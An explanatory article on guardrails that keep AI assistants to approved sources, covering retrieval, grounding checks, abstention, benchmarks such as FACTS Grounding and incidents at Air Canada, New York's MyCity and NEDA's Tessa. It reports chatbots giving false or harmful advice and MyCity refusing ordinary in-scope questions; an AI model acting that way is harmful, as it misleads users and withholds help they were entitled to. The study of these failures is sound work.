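# Guardrails that keep AI assistants to accurate, sourced and permitted answers, and how they are tested

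## What must a source-restricted assistant get right?

A source-restricted assistant is a chatbot that an organisation allows to answer only from a fixed set of documents, its approved sources. A pension provider, for example, might have one answer members' questions using only its own scheme guides and a few government pages. Organisations that deal with the public on money, health, law or government services often also forbid the assistant to tell a particular person what to do, though it may explain how something works.

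Both restrictions exist because of how the underlying software works. Most current assistants run on a language model, a program that predicts text. The model takes the text so far, split into tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software adds one of the likelier tokens to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Further training steers it towards helpful answers.

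Nothing in that loop checks whether a finished sentence is true. For example, web pages from before 2010 tend to complete "In the UK you can draw a private pension from the age of" with 50, most later pages with 55, and some recent ones with 57. A model trained on all of them gives each number some probability and may pick any of the three. Newer models get such facts right far more often than those of 2023, and many can search for current information, but their false answers still read as smoothly as true ones.

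Hence guardrails. A guardrail is a component or rule, outside or around the language model, that limits what the assistant may receive or say.

### The path of a question

In a fully equipped assistant a question passes through five stages, in this order.

1. **Input guardrail.** A check on the user's question before the model writes anything. It can turn away questions on other subjects, catch attempts to manipulate the assistant, or send someone in distress to a human.
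2. **Retrieval.** Software searches the approved sources for passages relevant to the question and hands them to the model.
3. **Drafting.** The model writes an answer from the question, the passages and the operator's standing instructions, which typically include an order to use only the passages.
4. **Output guardrail.** A check on the draft before the user sees it. It can pass the draft, cut or rewrite part of it, or replace it with a refusal. Declining to answer, in whole or in part, because support or permission is lacking is known as abstention.
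5. **Display.** The user sees the result, often with links to the sources.

Many services lack one or more of these stages. Even all five don't strictly limit the model to its sources, because the instruction to use only the passages is just more text for the model to continue from, and the model can still draw on everything it learned in training while it drafts. Mistakes also carry over from one stage to the next. If retrieval picks a bad page, for example, every later stage works from that page.

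### Accurate, grounded, permitted

An answer can go wrong in three separate ways. It is *accurate* if it is true when the assistant gives it. It is *grounded* if the passages that the model received support it, whether or not those passages are right. It is *permitted* if the operator and the law allow this assistant to say it. People often confuse these standards, especially the first two.

Suppose that in December 2026 someone aged 54 asks a pension provider's assistant, "Can I take money out of my pension?"

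The true answer is "usually not yet". The normal minimum pension age has been 55 since 6 April 2010 and will rise to 57 on 6 April 2028, according to the *Pensions Tax Manual* published by HMRC, the UK tax authority. A scheme may set a higher age. People can draw a pension earlier if they retire through ill health or have a "protected pension age", which some members keep under older scheme rules. Any other early payment is "unauthorised" and can be taxed at up to 55%, according to the government's online guidance, *Early retirement, your pension and benefits*.

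The dates matter to this person because anyone who is 54 in December 2026 will turn 55 before the rise. They can start drawing money between their 55th birthday and the rise, but after that they must wait until 57. Professional Pensions' *Schemes told to advise specific cohort of members ahead of NMPA change* (2026) identifies those affected as people born between April 1971 and April 1973. HMRC's *Newsletter 180* (2026) gives the example of a member who turns 55 on 1 March 2027 and takes one kind of lump sum that June. From 6 April 2028, that member cannot take another until 57. Pensions already in payment should carry on, under transitional regulations that were still in draft when HMRC's *Newsletter 184* (2026) came out in August. From April 2027, the same answer will no longer be right for every 54-year-old, because some will turn 55 only after the rise and will have to wait until 57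 to start.

Now consider what the assistant might draft.

An answer can be fully grounded in an approved source and still be false if the source is out of date. For example, an assistant might retrieve a 2009 leaflet that is still among its approved sources and draft the reply *"Yes. You can take money from your pension once you are 50."* This was accurate in 2009, since the minimum age was 50 from April 2006 to April 2010, according to another page of HMRC's *Pensions Tax Manual*. It is now false, and acting on it could cost the person more than half of whatever they withdraw. An output guardrail that compares the draft with the leaflet will pass it because the two agree.

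A source can also be out of date because of what it leaves out, which is harder to spot. In June 2026, the government's own page *Early retirement, your pension and benefits* gave the age as "usually after you're 55" and did not mention the 2028 change. An assistant working from that page could tell the 54-year-old that they can take the money whenever they like after their next birthday. Someone who then waited until May 2028 to make a first withdrawal, at 55 or 56, would be too young under the new rule.

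*"Usually not until you are 55. From 6 April 2028 the minimum age will be 57."* Both sentences are true, but suppose the model received only that same government page. The second sentence is then an unsupported claim, a statement that the supplied passages do not back; the model produced it from its training. Deciding whether to block it is hard because it is probably the most useful part of the answer, yet a guardrail that has only the passages cannot distinguish it from a sentence giving 58, or 2027. The operator's best remedy is to add an official page with the new age to the approved sources, and to keep adding pages as the rules change. *Budget 26* (Stapleton, 2026), for instance, reported that in October 2026 the government confirmed it would change the tax definition of terminal illness to give dying people easier access to their pensions. An assistant whose documents date from September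 has no support for that fact.

Given better passages this time, the model drafts this answer: *"Usually not until you are 55, or 57 from April 2028. Some schemes make members wait longer. You should transfer your pension to one that pays out at 55."* Every factual statement in the draft is true and grounded, but the last sentence is individualised advice, meaning a recommendation fitted to one person's circumstances. This provider's assistant is permitted to give only general information. The restriction matters here because a protected pension age belongs to a particular scheme. HMRC warns that a member with rights dating from before April 2006 can lose them by transferring out, unless the move is a "block transfer" or goes to another protected scheme. The assistant has not asked whether this person has such rights, which they could lose by following its recommendation.

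| Draft answer | Accurate? | Grounded? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money available from 50 | No | Yes, in the 2009 leaflet | Yes |
| Minimum age rises to 57, with no passage on the rise | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct ages, then "you should transfer" | Yes, in its factual statements | Yes, in its factual statements | No |

Grounding, permission and accuracy are worth distinguishing even when an operator forbids ungrounded statements, as many do, because each check needs different information. A grounding check compares the draft with the source passages. A permission check compares it with rules about what kinds of statement are allowed. An accuracy check requires knowledge of the world, which may be in neither the passages nor the rules.

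A draft that passes on all counts is not hard to write. It would give the current age of 55 and the coming rise to 57, say that the scheme may set a later age and that ill health or older rights may allow an earlier one, and refer the person to their provider to find out which apply, without adding anything else.

### Three incidents

**Air Canada.** In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called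 this "a remarkable submission", saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. The chatbot's answer was inaccurate and contradicted the company's own page, but it is impossible to tell whether it was ungrounded in the strict sense, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what sort of chatbot it was or what it drew on. The chatbot was permitted to answer, since explaining the refund policy was its job. In February 2023 the airline told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

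**MyCity.** New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in the autumn of 2023, on Microsoft's cloud platform. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY got answers that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, added that the bot approved of firing a worker who complains of sexual harassment, and of serving cheese that a rat had bitten. These answers were plainly inaccurate and very probably ungrounded too, since it is hard to believe that any city web page contained such guidance. They also contradicted the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, who brought up the Air Canada case on a panel and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite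 widespread evidence* (2024). The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would take. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in 2026, called it "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported.

Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and the US National Eating Disorders Association offered it to the public. In May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell posted that Tessa had recommended counting calories and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, according to Global News' *Eating disorder AI chatbot disabled after giving out weight-loss advice*. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) traced the behaviour to AI features added after the original design. This was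 a failure of permission, whether or not the advice was accurate. Such advice is common in material for people who want to lose weight, but the association's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said the language was "against our policies and core beliefs", in a statement that The Washington Times (2023) carried. The association took Tessa offline within a day or so of the post and described the removal as temporary.

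### Having a restriction and having one that holds

New York's chatbot was a source-restricted assistant. A launch report carried by Stirm Group said it was limited to trusted sources, at that point material from the city's Department of Small Business Services, to prevent misinformation. Tessa's operator believed its own chatbot was restricted even more tightly. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* quotes Thompson as saying that the arrangement with the contractor left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Both organisations would sincerely have said beforehand that they restricted what their chatbots could say.

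A contract, a system diagram or the settings can show whether a restriction exists, but only testing can show how reliably it holds. Tests need to measure at least how often the guardrail lets a bad answer through (a missed failure) and how often it blocks or alters a good one (a false alarm). Tightening a guardrail to reduce missed failures tends to produce more false alarms.

By 2025, the MyCity chatbot was refusing questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance, replying that it covered only New York City government topics. Those refusals look like false alarms, though a failed search of the sources could produce the same reply. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) describes how auditors asked about business waste disposal and were refused, then asked the identical question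 again and got a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. In one of the city's own reviews, the bot failed to answer 23 of the 48 questions it should have answered.

The city's technology office replied that the bot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the wrong number of questions. Using the number users actually asked, they calculated that accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. They recommended red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The office said it already did this and sent a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary had too little detail for the auditors to tell whether the testers had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

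## How is an assistant made to answer from approved sources?

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which combines the retrieval and drafting stages described above. With RAG, an operator can correct the assistant's answers about pension ages by replacing a document, without retraining the model. The operator can also trace an answer to its sources. According to *Explaining grounding* (Rijo, 2026), such an answer carries a record of the passages behind it, the search queries that found them, and the part of the answer that each source supports.

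### From document to draft

Someone first has to decide which documents count and record when each one took effect, when it stopped applying and whom it covers, because the software can't reliably work these things out from the text. If the 2009 leaflet in the earlier pension example is recorded with an end date of 5 April 2010, the software can exclude it before searching. The date of a page's last edit is a poor substitute, because an editor may have fixed a broken link on a page whose figures are years old. A filter that drops every rule not yet in force would also remove pages that people need. The pension age of 57 doesn't apply until 2028, but a member who is 54 now needs to know about it.

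Software then cuts the documents into passages, commonly of a few hundred words, because a large collection won't fit into the model's input and searching short passages finds the relevant text more precisely. A cut can separate a rule from its exception. One passage might end with "You can start taking money at 55" and the next begin with "unless your scheme sets a later age". If the search finds only the passage with the rule, the model can draft a grounded answer that is wrong for some members. Splitting a table is also a serious problem, because a row of figures means little without its column headings. Developers reduce these problems by cutting at headings, letting neighbouring passages overlap by a sentence or two, and attaching the document's title and dates to every passage.

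Next, an embedding model (a neural network, usually much smaller than the one that writes the answer) converts each passage into a vector, a list of often a thousand or more numbers. Developers train the embedding model so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software can therefore match a question about "getting at my savings early" to a passage on the "normal minimum pension age", although the two phrases share no words. It stores the passage vectors in advance and converts each question when it arrives.

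To rank the passages, the software computes the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and each passage's vector *p*:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out the vectors' lengths, so only direction counts. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a toy example with three numbers instead of a thousand, the question is (2, 1, 0), a passage on pension ages is (3, 1, 1) and a passage on changing your address is (0, 1, 3). The pension-age passage scores 7 ÷ (√5 × √11), about 0.94, and the address passage scores 1 ÷ (√5 × √10), about 0.14.

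A high cosine similarity suggests that two texts are about the same subject, but not that one answers the other. "You can transfer" and "you cannot transfer" may well score as similar, as may passages that differ only in a year or the name of a scheme. Many systems therefore also run a keyword search, which handles exact names and section numbers better, and merge the two lists of results. The ranking is also relative, so some passage comes top even when someone asks a pension assistant about parking permits.

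A re-ranker re-orders the best few dozen candidates from the initial search. It processes the question and each passage together, whereas the embedding model processed them separately, so it is more likely to distinguish a passage on private pensions from one on the State Pension. Because it is too slow to run on every passage, it can't recover one that the initial search missed.

The software keeps as many of the top passages as fit within a set limit. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often the supplied text held enough to answer questions from three test sets. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens increased that share modestly, and raising it further to 10,000 made almost no difference.

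The instruction comes last and might read "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." The model may still draw on its training, blend two conflicting passages, or miss the answer in a long text. Joren and colleagues found that the models of 2024 sometimes answered wrongly even when the passages held all the necessary information, so better searching alone can't solve the problem. In 2025, researchers at the software company Vectara reported in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models still added unsupported or contradictory statements when given relevant passages.

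### How far the instruction holds

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from Google researchers, tests fairly directly whether a model follows the instruction to answer from a supplied document. Every task comes with the right document attached, so the benchmark doesn't test retrieval.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 tasks, of which 860 are public and 859 are kept private so that outsiders can't tune their models to them. Contractors built each task around material from the web on subjects such as finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. Each prompt contains an instruction to use only the document, the document itself, and a request for a long answer, such as a summary, a rewrite or a reply to a question. The requests include explaining what a US appeals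 court concluded about medical marijuana prosecutions and giving the outcomes of a study of pregnancy after 40. The writers avoided tasks that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so the main difficulty should be keeping to the document.

Language models called judge models grade another model's answers. An answer passes only if the prompt supports every claim in it that needs support. Under that rule alone, a model could score well by being vague. Asked why a company's revenue fell, it could reply that the company "faced challenges", which is supported but unhelpful. The judges therefore also check whether the answer deals adequately with the request, and an answer that doesn't is ruled ineligible and fails. In the original version, all three judges had to agree that an answer was ineligible. The eligibility check lowered the scores by 1% to 5%.

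Jacovi and colleagues used a panel of judges because models tend to favour their own answers. The original judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated their own output about 3% higher on average. A model's final score is the average of the judges' verdicts. At launch, scores ranged from 61.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview to 83.6% for Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Version 2, released in December 2025, kept the same prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly revised their instructions. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025) chose this combination by comparing candidate judges with human labels on 320 answers. Google's data-science platform, Kaggle, now holds the private tasks, tests the models and publishes the results, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025).

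Scores from the two versions are not comparable. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on version 2. The preview may have differed a little from the later model, but most of the gap probably comes from stricter marking.

The table shows selected results from December 2025. The right-hand column is for a companion test, FACTS Search, in which models use a web search tool to answer hard factual questions.

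| Model | Grounding v2 (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 62.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 |

Keeping to a document is evidently a different ability from finding facts. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 20 points on Search but fell 5 points behind it on Grounding. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5 on Grounding, and then GPT-5.2 topped the Grounding leaderboard with 76.17%, as The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported in late March. Developers have since released stronger models, some of which may well score higher. But an operator who swaps in a newer model can't assume it will keep to the sources as well as the old one did.

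A score of 76% means that about a quarter of the answers failed, not that a quarter contain inventions. Some of the failures are ineligible answers, and the judges make mistakes. On the 320 answers with human labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly failed 17% of the grounded ones and GPT-5 27%. If they erred that often on every model, a model that never strayed from the document would score only about 78%. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrongly passed about half of the ungrounded answers and GPT-5 about a third. Until someone corrects for these errors, the benchmark is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them strays. Comparisons also need some care, because both judges were also tested as models and came second and third.

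My reading aside, no score on this board comes close to showing that an instruction is enough.

If a model made unsupported claims in only one answer in fifty, a pension provider answering 5,000 questions a day would still send out 100 such answers daily.

### Tighter restrictions

Besides instructing the assistant to use approved sources, operators can restrict the form of its answers. The least restrictive rule is to require a citation after every factual statement and reject any draft that lacks one. Software can easily check that a citation is present, but the citation may not support the statement. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted it. Checking for support requires a separate step, such as the service in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, which takes a draft answer, a set of source texts and a citation threshold. Requiring citations has minor drawbacks.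 It makes answers more cluttered and excludes some true statements that no passage covers.

Models can also invent web addresses. To prevent this, the software numbers the retrieved passages, the model cites a number, and the software fills in the address, rejecting any number that doesn't match a passage. Every link then leads to an approved page that one of the passages came from, though the page may not support the sentence beside it. The answers are almost as fluent, but the assistant can no longer send people to a useful page that the search missed, such as a complaints form, unless the operator keeps a short list of pages it may always link to.

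Structured output makes the model fill in a form instead of writing free prose. The operator defines the fields, such as a minimum age, a start date and a passage number, and the software blocks any token that would not fit the form as the model writes. A template then turns the fields into a sentence. This guarantees the format of the answer. The age field will hold a number, and if no field accepts free text, the model cannot add advice such as "you should transfer your pension". The number can still be wrong, although the software can check that it appears in the cited passage. The assistant can handle only questions for which someone has designed a form, and its answers sound formulaic.

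A stricter, verbatim rule allows the model only to select text from the passages. The software evens out differences in spacing and punctuation, then searches the source for each quotation character by character and discards any it can't find. This check, known as string matching, doesn't rely on a second model's judgement, so it can guarantee that every quoted word appears in an approved source.

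That guarantee covers only the quoted words, so if the model may introduce a quotation in its own words, the introduction can be false. A genuine quotation can also mislead by ending too soon, as when "You can take your pension at 55" comes from a paragraph that goes on to list the people who can't. Quoting whole paragraphs reduces this risk but is tedious to read. The rule also prevents much of what makes an assistant helpful, such as combining two pages into one explanation, working out what a date means for someone with a particular birthday, or putting a legal term into plainer words.

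In the strictest approach, people write every answer in advance and the model only picks one. A pensions specialist and a lawyer can then check each answer for accuracy, support and permission before any user sees it, which none of the looser restrictions allows. Tessa's operator seems to have believed that it had something like this. The model can still pick wrongly, for example by giving someone who asked about a workplace pension a correct answer about the State Pension, and the answers go out of date. The assistant also can't answer questions outside the list, and lists grow quickly. Ten subjects, five age bands and four types of scheme already make 200 combinations to write and keep current. An operator may therefore prefer to use pre-written answers only for subjects where a mistake would harm the user most, such as pension transfers, and let the model draft the rest.

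### Deciding when not to answer

None of these restrictions helps much if the passages don't contain the answer. The assistant should then abstain, which requires a way to detect that the answer is missing. A crude method is to refuse whenever the best cosine score falls below a minimum. That will probably block the question about parking permits, but not a question on the right subject that the passages don't answer.

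Joren and colleagues gave a more exact test. A supplied text is "sufficient context" for a question if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can apply it while a user waits. In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. A text that only places Ali in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The text has to settle the question, but it doesn't have to be true. The 2009 leaflet is sufficient context for the false answer "50", so the test doesn't detect outdated sources.

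The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand to test whether a model could apply the definition. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched the labels 93% of the time. FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper model, matched about 88%. FLAMe could only read short texts, so the researchers split each text into pieces of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole text as sufficient if any one piece was. This method can miss an answer whose parts are in different pieces.

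Joren and colleagues then used the Gemini labels to sort the answers of several models. Those models date from 2024 and are now outdated, but the results show why an operator might want a separate check that the supplied text is sufficient to answer the question. Supplying text reduced the share of questions the models declined from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Much of that change is welcome, since the text often held the answer. When it didn't, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. The researchers also trained open models on examples that ended in "I don't know", but these models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

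The models also got 35% to 62% of answers right when the text was insufficient. Sometimes they had the missing fact from training, and sometimes a yes-or-no question allowed a lucky guess. Joren and colleagues therefore decided against refusing every time the text fell short. They combined the sufficiency label *s* (1 or 0) with the model's own estimate *c* of the probability that its answer was correct, using logistic regression, a standard way of turning several signals into one probability:

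$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 c+\beta_2 s)}}$$

The researchers fitted the weights β to examples with known outcomes. The system abstains when the estimated risk exceeds a limit set by the operator, which might be strict for medical questions and looser where mistakes do little harm. The share of correct answers among the questions it answered rose by between 2% and 10%. The gain was smaller on the hardest questions, and in one case using the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence was no better than using confidence alone.

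This design suits an assistant that only has to be accurate. In a source-restricted assistant, a correct answer that goes beyond the passages is still unsupported, so the blunt rule that Joren and colleagues rejected fits better. That rule does withhold all those answers that would have been right.

More recent models still differ widely in how often they abstain. On the FACTS Search test, Cheng and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Opus declined 16.9% of questions and answered 88.2% of the rest correctly. Gemini 3 Pro declined only 4.4% and was about as accurate on the rest, at 87.6%. GPT-4.1 declined a similar share, 3.7%, but got just 67.1% of the rest right, so an operator can't judge an assistant's reliability from its refusal rate alone.

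An assistant can answer part of a question and decline the rest. Suppose a member asks, "When can I take my pension, and will my scheme charge me for it?" and the passages cover ages but not charges. A sufficiency check on the whole question would fail, and the member would get no answer. If the software splits the question and checks each part, the assistant can give the ages, say that its sources don't cover charges, and provide the scheme's phone number. This keeps the answer rate (the share of in-scope questions that the assistant answers) higher without allowing unsupported claims.

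A partial answer is risky when the missing part would change the meaning of the rest. For example, "You can take your pension from 55" could mislead someone who plans to wait until May 2028, because the minimum age will have risen to 57 by then. For subjects like this, an operator can list the conditions an answer must include, such as this rise, and have the assistant decline the whole question if the passages don't supply them.

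## How is a draft answer checked against its sources?

An output guardrail can compare a draft answer with the retrieved passages before the user sees it. Developers call this a groundedness or faithfulness check. Many of these checks assess each claim separately, because an answer often mixes supported and unsupported claims, and a single verdict on the whole answer doesn't show which part to fix.

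### One answer, step by step

Suppose the 54-year-old pension member asks what happens if they take their money early, and retrieval returns two passages. Passage A gives the usual minimum age as 55. Passage B gives the tax on unauthorised early payments as up to 55%. The model drafts: *"You can usually take your pension from 55. Taking it earlier can cost you up to 25% in tax, and the minimum age rises to 57 in April 2028."*

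The software splits the draft into claims, usually with the help of another language model. Each claim has to make sense by itself:

1. People can usually take a private pension from 55.
2. Taking a private pension before the minimum age can cost up to 25% in tax.
3. The minimum age for private pensions rises to 57 in April 2028.

Claim 2 now names the pension that the draft called "it". The splitter also has to keep qualifiers, because dropping "usually" from claim 1 would make it stronger than what the draft said. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker whose splitting model receives only the answer. If the model also received the passages, they might influence how it words the claims.

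Next the software matches claims to passages. With two short passages it can try every pair. With long documents it searches for the text closest to each claim, which can go wrong when an invented name or number shares keywords with a real passage. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by repeating the comparison after small changes, such as removing the best-matching evidence or stripping out punctuation, since a claim with genuine support should still match.

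The checker then gives each pair one of three labels. A passage *entails* a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. It *contradicts* the claim if they can't both be true. Otherwise it is *silent*. Passage A entails claim 1 and passage B contradicts claim 2. Neither passage mentions 2028, so both are silent on claim 3, even though it is true.

Many checkers produce a number instead of a label, or as well as one. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked a language model whether the source supported each claim, then compared the probabilities it gave to the replies "Yes" and "No":

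$$s=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

With invented probabilities, the pension draft might come out like this:

| Claim | P(Yes) | P(No) | Score *s* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pension from 55 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Entailed |
| 2. Tax of up to 25% | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 | Contradicted |
| 3. Rise to 57 in 2028 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.11 | Silent |

A checker's score of 0.97 is a model's estimate. It doesn't mean that the checker is right 97% of the time, and it isn't a logical proof of the kind that some rule-checking systems can give.

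The software has to combine the scores to judge the whole answer. The average here is 0.36, which would fail most thresholds, but averaging works poorly for longer answers. If nine claims scored 0.97 and one scored 0.01, the average would be 0.87 and the answer would probably pass despite the false claim. A stricter rule uses the lowest score, so one bad claim is enough to flag the answer. With a threshold of 0.50 for each claim, claims 2 and 3 both fail. Yu and colleagues' checker applies the same principle to labels.

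The software would release the draft if every claim had passed. Because two claims failed, it can either block the draft and send a refusal or try to repair it. The labels are more useful than the scores for repair, because both failed claims have low scores but need different fixes. Claim 2 needs the right figure from passage B. Claim 3 needs another search of the approved sources, and the software should delete it only if that search finds nothing to support it.

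Support for one claim may also be spread over several sentences. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a company's policy limits a promotional extension to the free-trial plan, then to new users who have verified their identity. Two sentences later, it allows one extension of seven days. The claim that verified new users can extend the free trial once, by seven days, follows only from those sentences combined. The checker tests each claim against overlapping windows of text. A contradiction in any window outweighs support elsewhere. If there is no contradiction, one supporting window is enough. In the example, no two-sentence window settles the claim, so the checker tests it against the full text and finds the support.

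Researchers usually report *precision*, the share of flagged answers that really contain an unsupported claim, and *recall*, the share of answers with an unsupported claim that the checker flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

On 408 test answers, the full-text pass raised recall from 65.5% to 71.8% and barely changed precision. On a larger set of 2,675 answers, it raised recall but lowered precision, leaving F1 unchanged at 0.845. So the extra pass mainly caught more bad answers and didn't noticeably reduce false alarms, although the free-trial example suggests it should.

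### Four kinds of checker

An *entailment classifier* is a fast, fairly small neural network trained on pairs of texts labelled as supported or unsupported. LettuceDetect, a closely related model, marks the individual words that the source doesn't support.

A judge model can also check a draft against its sources by following written instructions, with no special training. It can explain its verdict, but it is often slower, and its accuracy depends on which model is used and how the instructions are worded.

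In repeated sampling, the assistant's model answers the same question several times and software measures how much the answers disagree, on the theory that invented details vary between attempts. However, a model can repeat an unsupported claim consistently. If it learned in training that the pension age will rise to 57, it may well add that fact every time, whatever the passages contain.

The remaining family of methods uses *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict from those numbers whether an answer is supported. Older probes needed the activations of the model that wrote the answer, which an operator can't get from a closed commercial model.

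In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) removed that requirement. They gave the passages, question and finished answer to a separate open model and averaged the activations from one of its middle layers over the answer's tokens. They then fed the average to logistic regression, the method Joren and colleagues used to estimate the risk of a wrong answer.

The probe was fitted on 15,090 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which six models wrote answers from supplied text and people marked the unsupported words. It was tested on 2,700 other answers, of which 34.9% contained something unsupported. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer with unsupported content gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen answer without any. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

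| Checker | AUROC | F1 | Delay per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, an entailment classifier | 0.663 | 0.577 | 131 ms |
| Qwen2.5 3B as a judge | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 ms |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| 14B probe combined with LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 0.820 | at least 198 ms |

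The delays for MiniCheck and the judge were measured on different machines, so only the other four delays are comparable. Qwen2.5 3B's activations separated good answers from bad much better than its own yes-or-no verdict did. The same was true of all four models the researchers tried, by at least 0.166 AUROC.

That doesn't make judge models useless, because the judges here were small and all got the same untuned instruction, while the probe and LettuceDetect were trained on RAGTruth itself. When Rathmayr and colleagues applied their probes to summaries from another benchmark, AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.70. The probes' F1 was also only about 0.40 on answers from the two models that made unsupported claims least often, in roughly 10% of answers. Any checker's flags are less trustworthy when errors are rare.

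A stronger judge, GPT-4o, did well in *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026), which compared checkers on Llama-3-8B's answers to biomedical questions. GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 0.948 and took about 5.3 seconds per answer. SelfCheckGPT, which drew ten extra answers, reached 0.871 and took about 28.5 seconds. The researchers' own method measures the distance between the answer's activations and a vector for the evidence. It reached 0.942 and added less than a millisecond, but it needs access to the model that writes the answers. These tests were probably too easy, because the researchers produced the bad cases by swapping the supplied text for text that contradicted the answer. In a harder test, on questions that combine several facts, they supplied text that supported the answer only partly, and AUROC fell as low as 0.82.

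The broadest comparison is *OpenHalDet* (2026), in which Li, Fang and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. They used small open models to write the answers and GPT-4o mini to label them. The dataset closest to a source-restricted assistant was again RAGTruth. These are the AUROC scores of five detectors on it, by the model that wrote the answers:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
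|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (activations) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| MIND (activations) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| SAPLMA (activations) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version (sampling) | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Perplexity (token probabilities) | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The best detector for one model could be mediocre for another, so operators choosing a checker need to test it on answers from their own assistant, and again after changing the model. Perplexity, which only measures how improbable the answer's tokens were to the model that wrote them, did about as well as SelfCheckGPT and needed no extra answers.

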